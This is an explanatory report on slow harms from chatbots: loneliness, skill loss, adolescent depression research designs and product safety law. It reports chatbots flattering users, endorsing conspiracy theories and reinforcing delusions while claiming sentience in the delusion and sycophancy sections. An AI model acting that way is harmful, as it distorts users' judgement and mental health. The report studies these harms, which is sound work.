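Chatbots also help some people. Li and colleagues cite research in which people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion, in sessions spread over a week. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a randomised trial in which adults' symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than on a waiting list. That chatbot was built for treatment, so the result may not carry over to a general assistant.

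Other trials found neither harm nor benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A conversation with an AI can cheer somebody up this evening and still replace a phone call that would have helped them more over a year. In the trial of warm models, mood did improve after each conversation, but the improvement shrank over the weeks. No trial has run long enough to show which effect is larger.

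### Judgement and belief

The evidence that AI can distort someone's judgement is stronger than the evidence on loneliness, but only for effects within the next few minutes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. On average, the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only cases where the forum had decided they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

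In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. In another experiment, which used invented quarrels, telling people the reply came from an AI rather than a human made no difference. This suggests that disclosure rules like Article 50 of the AI Act may do little to counter the effects of flattery.

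All of these effects followed a single interaction. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do and did not check whether they later apologised. In the experiments with invented quarrels, the comparison reply also told participants that they were in the wrong, so part of the gap between the groups may come from that criticism rather than from the flattery the other group received.

#### Three weeks of flattery

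Even if one flattering conversation with an AI makes people surer of themselves, many such conversations do not seem to make them arrogant. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They recruited 1,400 Americans, of whom 1,364 appear in the results. Most held 12 conversations with GPT-4o over three weeks, on topics chosen because the user might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship. These participants were randomly assigned a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of the model, while a fourth group had no conversations.

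After three weeks, the sycophantic model's users were no less intellectually humble than the neutral model's users, and they did not rate themselves higher relative to the average person. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic model did not make participants blame the other party in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did. This seems to conflict with the results on quarrels. The results probably differ because a sycophantic model contrasts less with a neutral model than with one that disagrees, but the two teams also asked different questions. A study that runs both designs side by side is needed.

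Users of the sycophantic model spent as much time with other people as before, but they were less satisfied with their real social lives. Their satisfaction averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 for the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to participants comparing the people in their lives with the AI, which had come to seem almost as understanding.

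For a regulator, the main weakness of these results is that they compare one kind of chatbot with another. They are evidence that flattery does some harm, but weaker evidence about whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one. The model also kept no memory between conversations, unlike the assistants most people now use. Memory might strengthen the effect, although it made little difference to most outcomes in the trial of warm models.

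Users tend to like being flattered. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. In the experiments on quarrels, people trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A company therefore can't rely on ratings or complaints to find this harm, because users will tend to rate the flattering model well.

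#### Delusions

In the worst cases, a chatbot encourages a user's delusion, a belief that persists despite contrary evidence. Moore and colleagues obtained the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. About half the users developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed the AI's sentience. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

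The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. They often told users that their ideas had grand significance, and in all but one log they claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented themselves as sentient. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran about twice as long as otherwise. The researchers caution that the pattern could run either way. Flattery and intimacy may draw people further in, or people who are already drawn in may be the ones who write romantic messages.

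The logs show how a delusion can develop over months, which no experiment could ethically do. They can't show how often this happens or whether these people would have become ill anyway, because the researchers looked only at cases that had gone wrong. An AI model also did most of the coding, and it agreed moderately well with the human coders, about as well as they agreed with one another.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, but the paper reports results unflattering to Claude, which makes this less of a concern. The team used software to flag conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, to moral judgements that were not their own, or to actions at odds with their values. Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality appeared in fewer than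 one conversation in a thousand. It was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

Some flagged conversations seem to have harmed users. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it afterwards, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. But Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The team doesn't know why, and the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also rated conversations with this level of potential more favorably than average.

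The software was also limited in detecting slow harm because it assessed each conversation separately to protect privacy. It could catch Claude confirming a persecution fantasy in one conversation, but would probably miss a user whose opinions shifted slightly in each of 300 conversations. "Fewer than one in a thousand" is therefore an estimate of how often something looks seriously wrong in a single conversation. Nobody has a figure for how many people are slowly acquiring false beliefs.

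### Skill

Losing a skill is not always worth preventing. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The concern is losing skills that people still need when the AI is absent or wrong. The evidence on those skills comes mainly from three studies with quite different designs.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than classmates who had only their books and notes, but 17% worse on an exam they then took without the chatbot. The harm depended on the chatbot's design. Students who used a second chatbot, which gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the answers, did even better in practice and scored about the same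 on the exam as students without AI.

Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) reports a similar result in adults. In an experiment at Anthropic, 52 programmers, most of them junior, had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. Participants who asked it for explanations tended to score higher than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so something else about them may explain the difference.

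Both experiments were randomised. The students and programmers failed to learn something new, and they were tested soon after the lesson. Neither experiment measured the loss of an existing habit, which is what happened to the woman with the chatbot.

The closest evidence on losing an established skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

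If the software caused that fall, it is the most serious finding in this literature, because the doctors were experienced and a missed adenoma can kill. But the study was not randomised, so the patients examined without AI may have differed before and after the software was introduced, or the doctors may have been busier afterwards. The software also recognises images and has little in common with a chatbot, except that both can do a person's looking or thinking for them. Three months is too short to tell whether the doctors would have adapted, and the study did not test whether their skill returned after the software was removed.

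### Shared information and ideas

There is much less evidence about effects on society as a whole. Reliance is easy to document. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 24% of use was for seeking information and 29% for practical guidance. This is evidence that people use chatbots this way, but whether they end up worse informed depends on what they would have read otherwise and how often the chatbot is right.

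There is small-scale experimental evidence that AI can make ideas more alike. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative and better written, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. Those stories were also more similar to one another. This is an example of Smuha's egocentrism problem, because the collection as a whole lost variety but each writer gained and so had no reason to object.

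The study covered one session with one model, while writers in ordinary life draw on more than a single chatbot's suggestion. Concluding from it that culture would become more uniform requires an inference about millions of people over many years, which nobody has tested directly.

One study did find a sign of ambient exposure. *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, visits and new questions fell at Stack Overflow, a public forum where programmers answer one another's questions. It found no such fall in comparable communities on Reddit, where people may go more for social contact. A question put to a chatbot leaves no public answer for others to find, so even programmers who avoid AI may have less to read. This harm is plausible, but the study measured activity on the forum, not what programmers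 knew.

The larger fears, that a few assistants will narrow public debate or shift a whole population's opinions, rest on analogy. Li and colleagues draw their analogy from social media, where research has linked repeated exposure and feedback to later behaviour. They also note that the effects of social media vary considerably between adolescents, in both directions. An average effect on society, if anyone measured one, might therefore describe very few people.

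### How strong the evidence is

The grades below measure how well the studies show that AI caused the effect. A harm can be serious and still have a low grade, as delusions do.

| Possible harm | Strength of causal evidence | Longest follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment to a chatbot | Moderate. Kirk and colleagues randomised the model's warmth, but found no loss of well-being | Four weeks |
| Loneliness and less human contact | Weak to moderate. Zhao and colleagues found a small effect in one trial, while other trials found none or brief relief | Four weeks in a randomised trial; about 12 months in the correlational study by Zhang and colleagues |
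| Overconfidence in a personal conflict | Strong for the immediate effect in Cheng and colleagues; no sign of build-up in the related measures used by Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks |
| Less satisfaction with other people | Moderate. One randomised trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, comparing flattery with neutrality | Three weeks |
| Delusional beliefs | Weak. Moore and colleagues had 19 selected cases and no comparison group | Months of chat logs, with no planned follow-up |
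| Learning less | Strong in the short term, from the randomised studies by Bastani and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin | Tests soon after the lesson |
| Losing an established skill | Weak. One before-and-after study of colonoscopy, by Budzyń and colleagues | Three months |
| More uniform ideas | Moderate for one writing task, by Doshi and Hauser; inferred for society | One session |
| Narrower public debate or shifted public opinion | None direct; inferred from social media | None |

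## How can slow harm be traced to an AI system, and must regulators wait for proof?

Suppose a 15-year-old girl starts talking to a companion chatbot every day in September, and by the following June she is depressed. Her parents blame the chatbot. Her case alone can't show whether they are right, because some 15-year-olds become depressed every year without using a chatbot. The most reliable test would be a year-long randomised trial with thousands of teenagers, but the trials so far have lasted about a month. In one of them, described by Fortune (2026), people who confided in a chatbot became lonelier than a control group. Few ethics boards would let researchers give 13-year-olds a year of something suspected of causing depression. Researchers therefore have to infer the causes by observing what teenagers already do.

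### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

The simplest approach is to compare people who use AI a lot with people who don't. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues did this for 20,847 adults in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026) and found that daily users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. They pointed out that the result was equally consistent with depression leading people to use AI more.

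Some evidence from teenagers supports that explanation. *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice in 2022. Anxiety and depression in the spring predicted dependence on AI in the autumn, but earlier dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is a weak guide to today's chatbots. The influence may also run both ways. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Chatbot use predicted later loneliness on one measure, and feeling disconnected predicted later chatbot use on another.

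A chatbot's effect depends partly on what it replaces. If the girl's conversations replace sleep or evenings with friends, that loss may be how the harm happens. Researchers would then miss the harm from seeing friends less if they compared her only with girls who see their friends as often as she does. If the conversations replace an hour of scrolling through videos, the chatbot might be an improvement.

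The chatbot may change during the study. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, then temporarily restored the old model for paying users after a backlash, as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts. Users called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic". A year-long study of ChatGPT that began in June 2025 would have averaged the effects of two products that users experienced as quite different.

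Because a chatbot app adapts to each user, two girls using the same app may have different experiences even on the same day, one with a homework helper and the other with something like a boyfriend. An average effect of "daily chatbot use" may not describe the effect on either girl.

Finally, an AI system may affect people in the comparison group. A boy who never uses a chatbot may see less of a friend who does. If he becomes depressed as a result, the study counts him as an unexposed case, which makes the chatbot look safer than it is. Epidemiologists call this *interference*. Researchers can respond by comparing whole schools instead of individual pupils, though that requires many schools.

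### A design for the adolescent case

Parikh and colleagues outline a study of this question. The study resembles a *target trial emulation*, in which researchers specify the randomised trial they would like to run and then imitate it with observational data.

Only teenagers aged 13 to 17 with no previous diagnosis of depression would be eligible. This rule would exclude those who were already depressed when they started using a chatbot, except for some whose depression had not been diagnosed.

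The exposure is chatbot use over 12 months. Researchers would ask participants about it and also record it automatically on their phones, since people misjudge their own screen time. Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, show why the recording matters. They used data from a parental monitoring app on 6,488 children and teenagers, about a third of whom had used generative AI. The median user typed into these apps for about 11 seconds a day, while the heaviest user averaged nearly three hours. A survey that asked only "Do you use AI?" would put both in the same group. However, typing time leaves out most of the time a teenager spends reading the replies.

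The outcome is a new depressive episode, meaning either a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a standard questionnaire for adolescents. Researchers would also record *confounders*, factors that affect both chatbot use and depression. Parikh and colleagues list mental health at the start, family income and status, social media use, and peer relationships.

The analysis is hard because both chatbot use and its confounders change during the year. Loneliness in March could be a result of chatbot use in January and a cause of more use in April. If researchers adjust for that loneliness in the ordinary way, they remove part of the effect of January's use, but if they ignore it, they may blame the chatbot for effects of loneliness.

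*Marginal structural models*, one of the methods Parikh and colleagues recommend, handle this by weighting people. Suppose 80 of 100 lonely girls use a chatbot heavily in one month and 20 do not. The analyst counts each heavy user as 1.25 girls (1 ÷ 0.8) and each of the others as 5 (1 ÷ 0.2), so each group stands for all 100. Once the analyst does the same for girls who aren't lonely, loneliness no longer predicts who uses the chatbot heavily. The analyst repeats this for each month and multiplies each girl's monthly weights together. The method can't correct for anything the researchers failed to measure. If bullying drives girls to chatbots and also makes them depressed, and the researchers didn't ask about it, the result will still be wrong.

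Nobody seems to have carried out this study on adolescents, but a simpler version exists for adults. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) compared people who used AI at least several times a week with people who used it less, across survey waves from June 2024 to January 2025. At follow-up, the frequent users' depression scores were 0.18 points lower on a 27-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. This is evidence against a large average harm, and it suggests that confounding explains at least part of the roughly one-point gap the same team had found between daily users and non-users. But only 16.3% of participants returned for the follow-up, and the result doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people. If 1% of frequent users got worse by 10 points, the group's average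 would rise by only 0.1 points.

The adolescent study could start with an existing cohort. Born in Bradford: Age of Wonder follows secondary school pupils in an English city and now asks how often they use AI for each of several purposes, according to *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England* (Yap, Orben and colleagues, 2026). In a pilot with 1,443 pupils, about a quarter used AI daily, but only 5% did so for social reasons.

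#### What company logs leave out

Company logs cover far more conversations than any cohort study could collect, but they contain no non-users to compare with. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on logs alone to studying the effects of smoking using only data from people who buy cigarettes. Logs also don't record who has depression or what users do on other companies' apps. If a user stops logging in, the company can't tell whether she has made new friends or gone into hospital. Logs are a valuable measure of exposure only when researchers can link them to surveys or health records for the same people.

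### How many teenagers a study needs

Assume that 8% of teenagers who don't use chatbots develop depression in a given year, and that chatbot use raises this to 9.2%. These figures are illustrative. Researchers usually want 80% *power*, meaning that the study would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. They also want 5% *significance*, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, the study would wrongly report one only 5% of the time. The number needed in each group is then:

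(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.092 × 0.908) ÷ 0.012² ≈ 8,600

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle term reflects chance variation in the two groups, and 0.012 is the difference to be detected. Because the formula squares that difference, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

Smaller studies usually miss such an effect. With 2,000 teenagers per group, the chance of detecting it is about 27%, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence of safety. To have 8,600 per group finish the study, researchers would have to recruit about 53,000 per group if only 16.3% came back, as in the emulated trial.

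Defining exposure too broadly greatly increases the number of people a study needs. Suppose that only one user in ten uses chatbots heavily, and only heavy users suffer the rise of 1.2 percentage points. A study that lumps all users together would have to detect an average rise of 0.12 points, which takes about 800,000 people per group. Studying a single companion app avoids this dilution, but its users may be hard to find. Only 128 of the 6,488 young people in the study by Maheux and colleagues used Character.AI. At that rate, finding 8,600 users would mean monitoring more than 400,000 children and teenagers. Use has probably grown since those data were collected in 2024 and 2025, which would lower that number.

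For one girl, a rise from 8% to 9.2% adds little to her risk, but among a million users it means 12,000 extra cases of depression a year. A doctor could not tell which of the 92,000 total cases were the extra ones. If the chatbots prevented no cases, the chance that they caused a given user's depression would be about 13%. US civil courts generally ask whether the product more likely than not caused the injury, so most of these families would lose even if no one disputed the average effect.

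### Learning from sudden changes

Researchers can avoid some of these problems with a *natural experiment*, in which something outside users' control suddenly changes their exposure. A girl may start using a chatbot because she is unhappy, but her unhappiness doesn't determine when its maker withdraws a model. *Beyond Code* (2025) argues on these grounds for studying loss of access instead of adoption, since people who adopt a tool differ from those who don't. It cites research on Italy's ChatGPT ban that found no significant overall change in Italian software developers' output. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) similarly uses ChatGPT outages to study learning, because an outage limits access for strong and weak students alike.

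The best-known case involving AI companions began in February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data. Replika then removed erotic role play for users everywhere, without warning. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared posts in an online community of users before and after the change and found signs of mourning and worse mental health. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), posts related to mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total.

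This is causal evidence that taking away a companion can hurt people who are attached to it. It doesn't show that having the companion had hurt them, since people also mourn things that were good for them. The fivefold rise is in posts, not diagnoses, and some of it may come from the forum's moderators, who responded to the distress by posting links to suicide hotlines.

Studies of other changes have similar limits. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examined social media posts from the first 48 hours after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which is long enough to observe anger but not depression. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, matched 210,840 reviews of Character.AI to the version of the app in use at the time and found that some releases received much worse ratings. But a bad rating may mean that an update harmed users, or that it made the app safer and less fun.

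Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, came closer to measuring the effect of use. They compared the Reddit posts of 3,451 Replika users in the year before and the year after each user first posted in a Replika community. They then subtracted the change over the same period among similar people who did not use companions, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased, but so did attention to other people. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without Replika, which is doubtful here because users chose when to start. For example, a man who downloads a companion the week after his divorce would probably have sounded lonelier anyway.

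An age restriction gives a cleaner comparison. On November 25, 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Researchers could compare the change in depression among 17-year-old users with the change among 18-year-olds, who kept their access. But according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), the app's age limits are weakly enforced, and young people can sign up with a false age. If only 40% of the under-18s stopped, the measured effect would be 40% of the true effect, and the study would need about six times as many people to detect it. Some under-18s may also have moved to a rival app.

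Researchers can use new laws in the same way, as studies of phones and social media show. *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans* compares US states that banned phones in schools with weighted combinations of other states, using annual surveys of about 11,500 teenagers. Its results are still preliminary because most bans are recent. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that researchers studying Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s surveyed 507 Australian teenagers alongside a sample of Americans. The same approach would work for chatbot laws that start on different dates in different states, if someone surveys teenagers before the laws begin.

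### The case for acting early

Even a well-funded cohort study would need about a year to recruit participants, a year to follow them and some months to analyze the results. By then the company would probably have replaced the model, so a regulator that demanded proof of harm from the current model might never act. Parikh and colleagues note that newer models have already surpassed the ones examined in the most rigorous studies.

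Some harm may also be impossible to undo. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, point out that mental disorders most often begin at around 14 and can affect education and relationships for years afterwards. A girl who spends her adolescence depressed cannot get that time back once the research is finished. Changes in a market can also become hard to reverse once companies and users have built habits around a product.

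Companies control much of the data that researchers need and have little reason to share it unless they are required to. If regulators can act only on proof, companies benefit from not looking for harm. This is perhaps the strongest reason not to treat missing evidence as a sign of safety. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of the research on young people, similarly concludes that the evidence on companion-like uses is limited but does not allow policymakers to dismiss the risks.

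### The case for waiting

Restrictions remove benefits as well as risks. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* estimates from a national survey that 5.4 million Americans aged 12 to 21 had used AI for mental health advice, and that 92.7% of them found it helpful. They may have found the advice helpful without being helped, especially if the chatbot flattered them, but many might otherwise have had no advice. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), users discussing age restrictions objected that teenagers rely on companion apps for comfort and creativity, and that rules aimed at sexual content removed those uses too.

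Regulators may also be wrong about the cause. If depression leads to chatbot use and not the other way round, a ban would leave teenagers as depressed as before and take away one of their ways of coping. The Replika case suggests that a ban could make some of them worse.

Huang and colleagues place worries about AI in a series of technology panics that includes an earlier fear of radio addiction. Social media is the example most people think of, and researchers still disagree about its effects. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* describes a study in which heavier use did not lead to more anxiety or depression a year later, but a chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) argues that social media is harming young people at the scale of whole populations. Smithsonian Magazine (2026) calls the evidence of harm to most adolescents inconclusive after two decades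 of research, though it notes that few people dispute that some children are harmed.

This history shows that people can become alarmed before the evidence justifies it, but it is a poor argument for waiting. If twenty years of research did not settle the question for social media, waiting for proof about chatbots could in practice mean never regulating them.

### Matching the evidence to the rule

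Under the *precautionary principle*, regulators may act against a serious or irreversible harm before the science is settled. Neither this principle nor the 5% significance level determines how much evidence is enough. The 5% level limits how often researchers report effects that aren't there, but it doesn't account for the consequences of missing a real one.

A better standard depends on how much harm the rule would do if it were mistaken. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a one in five chance that chatbots cause the rise in depression from 8% to 9.2%. Among a million teenage users, that is an expected 2,400 extra cases a year. This could easily justify requiring companies to warn parents or make companion chatbots less warm with younger users. It would justify a ban much less strongly, because a ban would also affect the teenagers who benefit.

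Rules that are easy to reverse need less evidence than permanent ones. The UK government tested social media limits in 309 households for a month, giving each teenager a daily time limit, a night-time curfew or no social apps. Teenagers in all three groups reported better sleep and mood, though many felt cut off from friends, according to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*. Because every household got some restriction, it is unclear how much sleep and mood would have improved without one, but a trial like this is cheap to repeat with a control group.

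A rule can be easy to repeal and still do lasting damage to the people it affects. Replika let its earlier users restore erotic role play in March 2023, after weeks of distress. *The GPT-4o Shock* recommends gradual rollouts and a period in which users can choose the old or new model. If companies chose at random which users got the change first, researchers could also use those still waiting as a control group.

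Expiry dates force legislators to look at a rule again. Rules on slow harms need long expiry periods, since a rule that lapses after two years could end before anyone has measured its effect. If a rule ends unless regulators prove that it works, companies also have a reason to withhold their data. Legislators could remove that incentive by extending the rule automatically whenever a company has failed to supply the data researchers asked for.

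The remaining option is for regulators to decide in advance what evidence would trigger a restriction. This fits the advice in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) to treat policies as hypotheses that regulators test and revise. A regulator might commit to an age limit if a study finds at least one extra case of depression per 100 users a year and rules out chance. It might also commit to dropping the idea if the study rules out an increase of more than half a case per 100 users a year.

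Announcing these thresholds before the results are known makes it harder for either side to change its standards afterwards. The thresholds are still policy choices, and the second is harder to meet. If a study with 8,600 teenagers per group found no difference, its margin of error would be about 0.8 cases per 100. Reducing that to 0.5 would take about 23,000 teenagers per group. Regulators who want companies to demonstrate safety are therefore asking for more data than they would need to detect the harm in the earlier example.

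A trigger is also useless if nobody collects the evidence. A duty to collect it needs less justification than any of these restrictions because it doesn't limit how teenagers who benefit from chatbots can use them. The main drawback for them is a loss of privacy.

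## How does product safety law deal with products that harm slowly?

Product safety law developed around sudden failures, such as a heater catching fire or a toddler choking on a toy part. An investigator can examine the heater and say what went wrong. Slow harms need other methods. In the best-known American example, Congress restricted several of the chemicals used to soften plastic toys before commissioning much of the evidence about them.

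### The duty to report

Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) about any defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, and any product that creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The CPSC gives a company 24 hours to report once it has such information, and normally no more than 10 working days to investigate if it is unsure. The duty applies even if the product has not yet injured anyone.

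The CPSC's interpretation of the Act (2019) also covers slow harm. The agency tells companies to evaluate "chronic or long term health effects as well as immediate injuries" and lists epidemiological studies among the information that can trigger a report. One of its examples of a defect is a shoe sold for long-distance running whose design might injure muscles or tendons over those distances.

A product can be dangerous without being defective. A knife has to be sharp to be useful, so its sharpness is not a defect. In less clear cases, the agency weighs a product's usefulness against its risk, considering the nature of the risk, who is exposed to it, how obvious it is and whether warnings would reduce it.

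The reporting duty has a large gap, however, because it begins only when a company obtains information. The company must follow up complaints with due care, but it has no general duty to study its customers. A company that never checks how people are doing after a year with its product will have little to report. The agency must also keep most reports confidential, so outside researchers can't use them to look for patterns.

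It is doubtful whether the Act covers chatbots. It defines a consumer product as an "article", a word that clearly includes a talking teddy bear with a chatbot inside but does not naturally describe a program that runs on a company's servers.

### The phthalates case

In 2008 Congress permanently banned three phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, from toys and child care articles at concentrations above 0.1%. It provisionally banned three more from child care articles and from toys that fit in a child's mouth. It also told the CPSC to convene a Chronic Hazard Advisory Panel of independent scientists and to decide whether to keep the provisional bans after the panel reported. The CPSC's *Prohibition of Children's Toys and Child Care Articles Containing Specified Phthalates* (2017) explains how the panel and the agency reached their conclusions.

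The Chronic Hazard Advisory Panel (2014) first reviewed the harm phthalates can cause. When researchers gave certain phthalates to pregnant rats, the male pups produced less testosterone and had malformed genitals and lower fertility. The evidence in people was weaker, and the panel said only that exposure in the womb may contribute to similar effects.

It then estimated exposure, mainly from urine samples collected in a national health survey and a study of mothers and infants. Americans were taking in many phthalates at once. Most of the exposure came from food and personal care products, which the CPSC does not regulate.

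Experiments had shown that the effects of these phthalates add up, so the panel combined them in a *hazard index*. For each chemical, it divided a person's exposure by the level at which the risk is negligible, and added the results. If a pregnant woman's exposure to three phthalates is 50%, 40% and 30% of those levels, each exposure is acceptable alone, but her index is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2. An index above 1 means that harm is possible.

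The typical pregnant woman had an index of about 0.1, but roughly 10% of pregnant women were above 1, and the top 5% were at about 5 or higher. About 5% of infants were also above 1. An average would have hidden this problem, and it could hide a similar one among heavy users of companion chatbots.

The most disputed chemical was DINP, one of the three under a provisional ban. It looked safe by itself. The dose that caused no harm in animals was at least 640 times the exposure of highly exposed infants, and regulators usually consider a margin of 100 to 1,000 adequate. The panel still recommended a permanent ban because DINP added to the combined effect of phthalates on male hormones. It recommended lifting the other two provisional bans because those chemicals did not affect male hormones, and banning four more phthalates that did. Manufacturers were not using three of those four in toys,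 but the panel had warned that removing one phthalate was likely to increase exposure to a similar one. The CPSC adopted these recommendations in October 2017 by three votes to two, and extended the ban on DINP to all toys.

By then, exposure had fallen. Industry objected that the panel's data were a decade old and that toys accounted for only a small part of the risk. In 2021 a federal appeals court found that the agency had changed its main justification without letting the public comment and had not weighed the costs and benefits of keeping the ban on DINP. The court left the rule in force while the agency fixed these problems. In *Prohibition of Children's Toys and Child Care Articles Containing Specified Phthalates* (2022), CPSC responded to new comments, decided that the rule needed no revision and closed the matter, 14 years after Congress had acted.

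The provisional bans took effect in February 2009 and protected children while the panel finished its report, which came more than two years late. The ordinary procedure would have left them unprotected for longer. The U.S. Code's *Chronic Hazard Advisory Panels* provision covers cancer, birth defects and gene mutations, and the Code forbids the agency to start making a rule about any of these until a panel has reported. Depression and dependence are not covered, so the agency could act on them without a panel, but it would also have no standing process for gathering the scientific evidence.

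A hazard index for AI is a long way off. The panel had measurements of phthalates in urine, animal studies from which to set a negligible-risk level, and evidence that the doses add up. Researchers have no equivalents for a teenager who uses a companion app, a homework assistant and a personalised video feed. Regulators could more easily adopt the decision to judge a product by what it adds to a person's total exposure, and to set the rule for the most exposed people instead of the typical user. The case also shows that a regulator can restrict a product without identifying a particular child it injured.

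### Europe's general safety rules

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 13, 2024, requires consumer products to be safe even where no specific standard exists. Manufacturers must analyse a product's risks before selling it and report serious accidents afterwards. The Regulation's description of an accident includes illness and chronic health effects.

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation goes further than American law on mental health. Its preamble cites the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being, and says that safety assessments of digitally connected products should consider risks to mental health, especially children's. A preamble guides interpretation but doesn't create duties. The regulation's binding criteria for assessing safety include a product's ability to learn and change.

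It is unsettled whether any of this applies to a chatbot used through a website. The Regulation defines a product as any "item", connected to other items or not, but does not mention software in the definition. A regulator could argue that an app is an item, while a provider could reply that it sells a service. The AI Act's preamble calls the Regulation a safety net for AI systems "related to products", which describes the teddy bear better than a chatbot on a website. An authority that wanted to act on a companion app would probably have to win this argument in court first.

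### Suing after the harm

Injured people can also sue under product liability law, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to prevent harm. In most American states, an injured person can argue either that the company *failed to warn* of a danger it knew or should have known about, or that the product had a *design defect*, often by showing that a safer design was feasible. Either way, they must also prove that the missing warning or defect caused the injury.

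The first major chatbot case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to one of its characters, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue, saying she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

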